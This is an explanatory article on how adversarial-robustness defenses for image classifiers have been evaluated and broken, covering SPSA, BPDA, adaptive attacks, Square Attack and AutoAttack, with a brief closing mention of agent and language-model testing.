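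Vanishing gradients would make a gradient-based attack fail whether or not adversarial examples existed. Uesato and colleagues therefore ran SPSA, which needs only the model's outputs, and PixelDefend's accuracy fell from 75% to about 10%. The standard error of a 10% accuracy measured on 100 images is only 3 percentage points, so the small sample is less of a concern than their use of their own version of PixelDefend, which raises an image's probability by gradient descent instead of one pixel at a time. They acknowledged that exact values might differ between implementations. The original version repaired 3.6 images per second, so a full SPSA run of about 0.8 million evaluations would have taken more than 60 hours per image.

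### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues' version of adversarial training uses PGD to generate its training examples. The network stays differentiable, so Uesato and colleagues saw no obvious reason for PGD to miss adversarial examples. But training could still produce gradient masking by accident. Song and colleagues had trained a network on examples from a one-step gradient attack. At ε = 8, its accuracy was 91% against that attack but only 7% when they repeated the gradient step several times.

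To check for a subtler form of the same problem, Uesato and colleagues ran SPSA on a network trained with PGD. SPSA probes more widely, so it might do better if the loss surface were so jagged that exact gradients misled the attacker. It did slightly worse than PGD, as the network kept 51% accuracy under SPSA and 47% under PGD. SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 2 of 1,000 images, and these figures imply that PGD succeeded where SPSA had failed on about 42. The two attacks reached similar margins on almost every image.

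Mądry and colleagues had earlier restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. Those runs all relied on gradients and could have shared a weakness, so SPSA provides a partly independent check. Running PGD for more steps also changes little. In tests reported in *ME-Net* (2019), the accuracy of a network trained by this method fell from 47.2% after 7 steps to 45.0% after 1,000. Uesato and colleagues called their evidence "far from conclusive", and 47% remains an upper bound on the network's true adversarial accuracy.

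### Obfuscated gradients and BPDA

Of the 13 defense papers accepted at another major conference, ICLR 2018, nine claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested these nine in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, posted about two weeks before Uesato and colleagues posted their results on February 15, 2018. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and his co-authors broke six of these completely and one partially, but they could not break adversarial training, one of the two defenses that did not rely on obfuscated gradients. One of the six they broke completely was a measure for detecting adversarial examples, which its developers had not intended as a defense.

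They distinguished three types of obfuscated gradient, each of which calls for a different attack:

- **Shattered gradients** come from non-differentiable steps such as thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000.
- **Stochastic gradients** come from random choices in the defense. One defense randomly switched off units in the network, and its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Averaging the gradient over ten random draws at each step reduced its accuracy to 0% at ε ≈ 8.
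- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from very long computations, as in PixelDefend. The matching attack is reparameterization, which searches only among images that the defense should leave unchanged, so the attacker does not have to follow gradients through the long computation.

For shattered gradients, the researchers developed backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which they also used against PixelDefend. A gradient computation has a forward pass, which calculates the model's output, and a backward pass, which works out how each input affected that output. BPDA runs the real defense $t$ in the forward pass but replaces it with a smooth approximation $g$ in the backward pass. Many defenses return an image close to the one they received, so $t(x) \approx x$ and the attacker can simply use $g(x) = x$, whose derivative is 1. The gradient of the complete model is then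 approximately

$$\nabla_x\, m(t(x)) \approx \nabla_z\, m(z)\Big|_{z = t(x)}$$

The attacker transforms the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the transformed image and applies it to the original. A transfer attack leaves out $t$, whereas BPDA computes each gradient at the image the classifier receives. If JPEG compression erases part of a perturbation, the next gradient is therefore computed without that part. BPDA requires a reasonable guess at $g$, which SPSA does not, but it uses one gradient per step where SPSA needs thousands of model evaluations.

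Four of the nine papers also appear in the study by Uesato and colleagues. Neither group broke adversarial training, the subject of one of these papers, but both broke defenses from the other three. For the input transformations of Guo and colleagues, the ICLR re-test fills the gap that the JPEG experiment left. BPDA, combined with averaging for the random transformations, got around all five and reduced accuracy to 0% even for the strongest. That test limited the overall size of the perturbation rather than the change to each pixel. The defense might hold up better against an attacker who lacks full information about the quilting process.

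Both groups broke random resizing by averaging gradients, but under different conditions. Uesato and colleagues allowed a change of only 2 per pixel and accepted any wrong answer. Athalye and colleagues allowed about 8, which makes an attack easier, but required a specific wrong answer chosen in advance, which makes it harder. They counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten, and accuracy still fell from 32.8% to 0%.

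For PixelDefend, both groups used a budget of about 8 and got almost the same final accuracy, 10% with SPSA and 9% with BPDA, but they started from different figures. Uesato and colleagues measured 75% on their own version against a one-step transfer attack, while the other group used the 46% that Song and colleagues had published for an ordinary ResNet classifier. The obscurity is therefore at least 65 percentage points by the first calculation and 37 by the second. Both can be correct, because obscurity depends on the model and the original attack. Song and colleagues themselves reported 61% for a different classifier. The final accuracy of about 10% is more useful for judging the defense, since a weak original test can make the obscurity look large.

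### What if a defense has several parts?

Both groups attacked most defenses one at a time, but some of the published systems combined several. The system that finished second in the 2017 competition combined random resizing with ensemble adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples computed on several other networks. It scored 0.924, compared with 0.773 for the adversarial training alone.

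Uesato and colleagues replied that they wanted to isolate the effect of each idea. They added that combining defenses does not affect their main claim, which is that obscured defenses create a gap between measured and true robustness. This is a fair answer with respect to the claim about measurement, but it does not show how robust the combined systems are.

Athalye and colleagues answered the objection more directly in their conference talk. They accepted that they had usually broken the parts separately, but said that combining several weak defenses rarely produces a strong one unless there is a reason to think they compensate for each other's weaknesses. They cited *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), in which He, Wei and colleagues found that an attacker who adapts to the combination can defeat each of the three combined defenses they studied with small perturbations.

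Some of the tests combined a defense with adversarial training. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network made it no more robust, and training with thermometer encoding made the network less robust than adversarial training alone. The encoding's designers had reported 80% accuracy for the combination at ε ≈ 8, but BPDA reduced this to 30%, compared with about 50% for adversarial training without the encoding. This is probably because the designers had trained the network against a weak attack, so it never learned to resist a strong one.

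None of this directly measures the second-place competition system, but there is reason to doubt it because its other component, ensemble adversarial training, was also weak against white-box attacks. A network trained this way kept only 5% accuracy when Guo and colleagues ran a repeated gradient attack on it.

### Does an expensive attack count as protection?

Song and colleagues needed about 10 hours to compute 100 attack images for PixelDefend, and they cited this time as one sign of the defense's strength. Athalye and his co-authors rejected this reasoning. They wrote that one defense is no more robust than another just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. They saw no point in limiting an attacker to, say, fewer than several thousand steps. In the talk, they said a little more cautiously that making the attacker think more is "not (usually) progress".

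Uesato and colleagues treated the large amount of computation SPSA needed on PixelDefend as a form of obscurity, so they worried that a longer search would find still more adversarial examples and put the true accuracy below 10%. This fits their definition of adversarial risk, which doesn't depend on how long a bad input takes to find.

The main obstacle to attacking PixelDefend was its long backward pass, which BPDA avoids. Cryptography also relies on attacks requiring too much computation, and Mądry and colleagues made this comparison when they proposed robustness against all attackers who use only gradients. But a cryptographer can choose a key long enough to put the best known attack out of anyone's reach, and PixelDefend had no similar safeguard.

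The computation an attack requires can still deter a real attacker with little money or time, but it also burdens the developer. Uesato and colleagues noted that gradient-free attacks such as SPSA are orders of magnitude less efficient than gradient-based attacks, so the adversarial training methods of the time would not be practical for a non-differentiable model.

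## How the SPSA check has been used since, and where it misleads

Since 2018, researchers have used SPSA more to check the results of gradient attacks than to break defenses. Carlini and colleagues gave the rule behind this check in their 2019 guidelines. Gradient attacks should find at least as many adversarial examples as gradient-free ones, because a white-box attacker can do everything that an attacker who sees only outputs can do, and can also compute gradients. If a gradient-free attack finds more, the evaluator should suspect gradient masking and try to improve the gradient attack.

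The guidelines recommend comparing the attacks image by image, because averages can hide images that one attack missed. Suppose PGD fools a model on 40 of 100 images and SPSA fools it on 35, including 15 that PGD missed. The model is then vulnerable on at least 55 images, which the two totals alone don't show. The evaluator should then look for something those 15 images have in common.

If SPSA beats PGD, something is wrong with the gradient attack, but a win for PGD doesn't prove the gradients are sound, because the SPSA run may have been poor. Carlini and colleagues warned that SPSA has many settings that can be hard to tune, and that the gradient-free attacks of the time did badly on models that make random choices.

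Randomness in a model makes SPSA's slope estimates noisy, because SPSA divides the difference between two outputs by 2δ, where δ is the probe size. If the model's random choices add independent noise with standard deviation *s* to each output, the noise in the slope estimate has standard deviation *s*/(√2 δ), or about 71*s* at the usual δ of 0.01. Using the same random draw for both probes removes much of this noise, but the evaluator must control the model to do that.

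### A sound use

Uesato and Kohli used the check on a model of their own in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019). Adversarial training seems to need much more data than ordinary training, and labels are expensive. So the researchers had an ordinary classifier guess labels for 200,000 photographs from an uncurated web collection, and added these to the CIFAR-10 training set.

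Their strongest network kept 61.1% accuracy under PGD at ε = 8 and 64.9% under SPSA with a batch size of 8,192 and 40 iterations. The two attacks reached similar margins on most images, and SPSA rarely did better, as expected when gradients are informative. The SPSA run was also a serious attempt, because by the cosine formula given earlier, 8,192 directions on a CIFAR-10 image (3,072 pixel values) give an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is about 0.85.

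Both attacks still missed many adversarial examples. The researchers also ran the MultiTargeted attack, which reduced accuracy to 56.30%, so the model's obscurity to PGD was at least 4.8 percentage points. MultiTargeted runs a separate search for each wrong class, lowering the margin between the correct class and that one, instead of always lowering the margin over the closest rival.

On some of the images where only MultiTargeted succeeded, PGD reached different losses from different random starting points. The researchers took this as evidence of gradient masking on those images, which the SPSA comparison had not revealed. They used SPSA well because they treated it as one check among several and reported their lowest figure, 56.30%, as the network's robust accuracy.

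### The Max-Mahalanobis loss

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, relied on the same check, and it misled them. Their defense changes how a network learns to separate classes. The network turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers called features, $z$. Before training, the designers fix one point in feature space for each class, the center $\mu_y$, and spread these centers as far apart as possible. Training then minimizes the Max-Mahalanobis center loss,

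$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MMC}}(z, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|z - \mu_y\|^2$$

which pulls the features of each image toward the center of its class. The network labels a new image by the nearest center. Pang and colleagues hoped that packing the features of each class closely together would make the network more robust without the expense of adversarial training.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, later attacked the defense with a different loss. These are the accuracies that the two groups reported on CIFAR-10 at ε ≈ 8:

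| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SPSA, batch size 128 | 57.0% |
| SPSA, batch size 4,096 | 41.0% |
| SPSA, batch size 8,192 | 37.0% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 36.0% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 24.8% |
| Attack by Tramèr and colleagues | under 0.5% |

The defense's true accuracy was close to zero, but it passed the guidelines' test because SPSA never beat PGD. PGD had missed adversarial examples for about 24% of the images, and the largest SPSA run had missed them for about 36%. Pang and colleagues saw SPSA's results approach PGD's as the batch grew, and concluded that the robustness was real and not a product of gradient masking.

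The SPSA attack had not converged, since doubling the batch from 4,096 to 8,192 had lowered accuracy by another four points. The runs also lasted only 10 iterations, and accuracy under PGD fell by 11 points between 10 and 50 steps. Pang and colleagues credited their main SPSA settings to the 2018 paper, although their batch of 128 was far smaller than the one it used.

A longer run might not have helped much, because SPSA and PGD minimized the same function, though they obtained its gradient differently. On CIFAR-10, the cosine similarity between SPSA's estimate and the true gradient rises from about 0.20 with 128 directions to 0.85 with 8,192. As the batch grows, SPSA behaves more like a slower version of PGD, which is probably why the two were only one point apart after 10 steps. Their agreement suggests that the gradient was accurate, but it is not evidence that following the gradient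 leads to adversarial examples.

### Was the original test adaptive?

The two groups gave conflicting accounts of what that shared objective was. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that the original evaluation used standard attacks, such as PGD on the cross-entropy loss, and no adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defense. They found that the network's largest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200. With a gap that wide, the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero and its gradient vanishes. SPSA would have the same problem, because the loss would be zero at both probes unless one of them came close to changing the network's answer.

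They first divided all the logits by a constant, which can't change the classifier's predictions. But accuracy under attack fell from 24% to 18%, which suggests that the loss had been hindering the attack. They then replaced cross-entropy with the squared distance between the image's features and the center of a wrong class, and minimized it for each wrong class in turn. This reduced accuracy to below 0.5%.

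Pang and colleagues had described their tests differently. According to their paper's section on adaptive attacks and the formulas in its appendix, PGD and SPSA both attacked the Max-Mahalanobis loss itself. Untargeted attacks pushed the features away from the center of the correct class, while targeted attacks pulled them toward the center of a chosen wrong class. The targeted objective is the same one Tramèr and colleagues used, apart from a factor of ½.

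On the written record, then, the original attacks were adaptive, but they could still have been weak. Suppose two classes have centers at (10, 0) and (−10, 0), and an untargeted attack moves the features of an image from the first class to (30, 0). The attack has done very well by its own objective, because the features are now 20 units from the correct center. But they are 40 units from the wrong one, so the classifier still gives the right answer. This attack fails the first heuristic of the 2018 paper, since even unlimited computation might not produce a misclassified image. In their appendix, Pang and colleagues recommend a different objective for causing misclassification, the difference between the two distances, but they used it only in another attack and not in PGD or SPSA.

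The targeted attack doesn't have this flaw, yet the network kept 26.6% accuracy after 50 steps of it. The most likely explanation is the number of targets. Pang and colleagues describe a single target class for each attack, while Tramèr and colleagues tried every target class and needed only one to work. If nine attempts each failed on 26.6% of images independently, all nine would fail on almost no images. Real attempts are far from independent, however, and the two papers don't establish how much of the gap the number of targets explains.

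Tramèr and colleagues found a similar problem with a defense that flags an image as adversarial if its logits shift too much when random noise is added. Its designers had run PGD averaged over the noise and claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks at ε = 8. But PGD makes the model abnormally confident in the wrong class, and the detector responds to that. When Tramèr and colleagues instead made the attack imitate the logits of an ordinary image from another class, still averaging over the noise, the detector caught none of the resulting images. They attacked 13 recent defenses, nearly all published with adaptive evaluations, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one.

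### k-Winners-Take-All

A gradient-free check is much more useful when the gradients are unreliable, as with k-Winners-Take-All, a defense that masks gradients on purpose. In each layer, the network keeps only the *k* largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, making the prediction jump. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the margin along a random direction and saw plateaus separated by sudden jumps, all within a 0.1% change to the input.

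Its designers reported 50.0% accuracy at ε = 8 for a version with adversarial training and 13.1% without. They had used gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and a transfer attack from a separately trained copy of the network, but no attack that queries the network's outputs directly. Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps and found that the loss fluctuated wildly, so the attack seemed to succeed only by chance.

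They concluded that the attacker needed information from a wider region around the image. Their final attack, like SPSA, used pairs of random offsets on opposite sides of the current image, but it averaged gradients where SPSA takes differences between outputs:

$$g(x) \propto \sum_{j=1}^{10{,}000} \big[\nabla L(x + \delta_j) + \nabla L(x - \delta_j)\big]$$

Here $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, and each $\delta_j$ is normally distributed noise with standard deviation 8/255. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary version and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one, so the defense had removed the robustness that adversarial training normally provides.

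This attack would fail on the staircase function described earlier, because every gradient there is zero and so the average is zero too. It works on k-Winners-Take-All because averaging the slopes on the separate plateaus gives a helpful direction, even though each slope is useless alone. It also takes two million gradient computations per image, so it doesn't save computation compared with SPSA.

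### Square Attack and AutoAttack

Some kinds of gradient masking can mislead attacks that estimate gradients, including SPSA, as well as attacks that compute them. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce et al., 2019) proposed an attack that does neither. It begins by adding vertical stripes to the image, each changing the pixels by the full budget, up or down. At each step it then changes the pixels in a randomly placed square, again by the full budget, and keeps the change only if the margin falls. The squares shrink as the search goes on.

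Squares suit the networks under attack, which process images through small square filters. On an undefended ResNet-50, the attack needed 73 queries on average, compared with 401 when it changed the same number of pixels scattered at random, each up or down independently. The square-based attack has only one setting to tune, the initial size of the squares, so a badly configured run is less likely than with SPSA.

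One of the experiments by Andriushchenko and colleagues shows how the rule in the guidelines can mislead. They attacked the network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained on handwritten digits, limiting the overall size of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. At a budget of 2.0, on pixel values from 0 to 1, accuracy was 79.6% under one run of PGD and 80.1% under Bandits, an attack that estimates gradients from outputs. Square Attack reduced accuracy to 16.7%, but an evaluator who compared only PGD and Bandits would have seen no sign of masking.

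Square Attack can also miss adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 16, a model defended with logit squeezing kept 7.2% accuracy under Square Attack, but only 1.7% under PGD with 100 random restarts. Square Attack works best alongside strong gradient attacks, which is how AutoAttack, the test behind the RobustBench leaderboard, now uses it. Square Attack has largely displaced SPSA as the standard gradient-free check on image classifiers.

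AutoAttack also makes it easier to measure progress. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, the best leaderboard accuracy in Bunzel's 2026 survey is 75.28%, which is 28 points above the 47% that adversarial training achieved under PGD in the 2018 paper. The real improvement is probably a little larger, because the older figure came from a weaker test. In their 2019 study, Uesato and colleagues ran the MultiTargeted attack on a network released by Mądry and colleagues and measured an accuracy of 44.54%.

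A fixed set of attacks can still fail to break an unusual defense. Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have worked on all 13 defenses they attacked.

### SPSA in a 2026 study

Researchers still use SPSA, especially on models other than standard neural networks. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (November 2026), Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues tested kernel machines, which label an image by its similarity to each training image. They found these models more robust than ordinarily trained neural networks on most of their image datasets, and used SPSA to check for gradient masking.

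SPSA exposed gradient masking in one type of model, the Laplacian random-feature classifier, by reducing its accuracy well below the figure for gradient attacks. This classifier approximates a kernel machine with many random waves, whose frequencies are drawn from a distribution that occasionally produces enormous values. Yadav and colleagues think these rapid waves make the gradient misleading. SPSA's probes are far enough apart to average over them. The researchers therefore warned readers not to take this model's accuracy under gradient attacks at face value.

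This positive result is solid, because any adversarial example SPSA finds is real, whatever settings it uses. The negative results are weaker. For the Gaussian version of the same classifier, accuracy was consistently higher under SPSA than under PGD, so Yadav and colleagues concluded that there was no masking. The Max-Mahalanobis network had produced the same pattern.

The strength of a negative result depends partly on the number of SPSA samples and the size of the image. With 32 random directions, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about 0.20 on a 784-pixel image from FashionMNIST, one of the datasets in the study, but only 0.10 on CIFAR-10. With 16 directions, the figures are 0.14 and 0.07. A run with so few samples can reveal severe gradient masking, particularly on small images. But a negative result from such a run is weak evidence, and the evaluator should at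 least increase the batch until the accuracy stops falling.

The study's other limitation, which more samples would not address, is that all its attacks on images used cross-entropy. The researchers ran only one attack from AutoAttack, the gradient attack that uses this loss. One kernel machine kept 73.4% accuracy on a set of handwritten Japanese characters at ε = 40, compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained neural network. The result may well be right, but an attack on the margin, or Square Attack, would test it in a way that another cross-entropy attack cannot.

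### Agents and language models

Uesato, Kohli and other DeepMind researchers also extended worst-case testing to reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error, in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018). They studied simulated driving and humanoid control, where a well-trained agent fails so rarely that there are few examples to show where it fails. They therefore trained a predictor on the failures of weaker agents and used it to choose difficult starting situations for the final agent. This method found failures orders of magnitude faster than random testing. The researchers corrected for the biased choice of situations, so they could still estimate how often the agent would fail in normal use.

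Language-model developers have since had the same problem with weak tests. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that most of the defenses they examined failed against stronger adaptive attacks.
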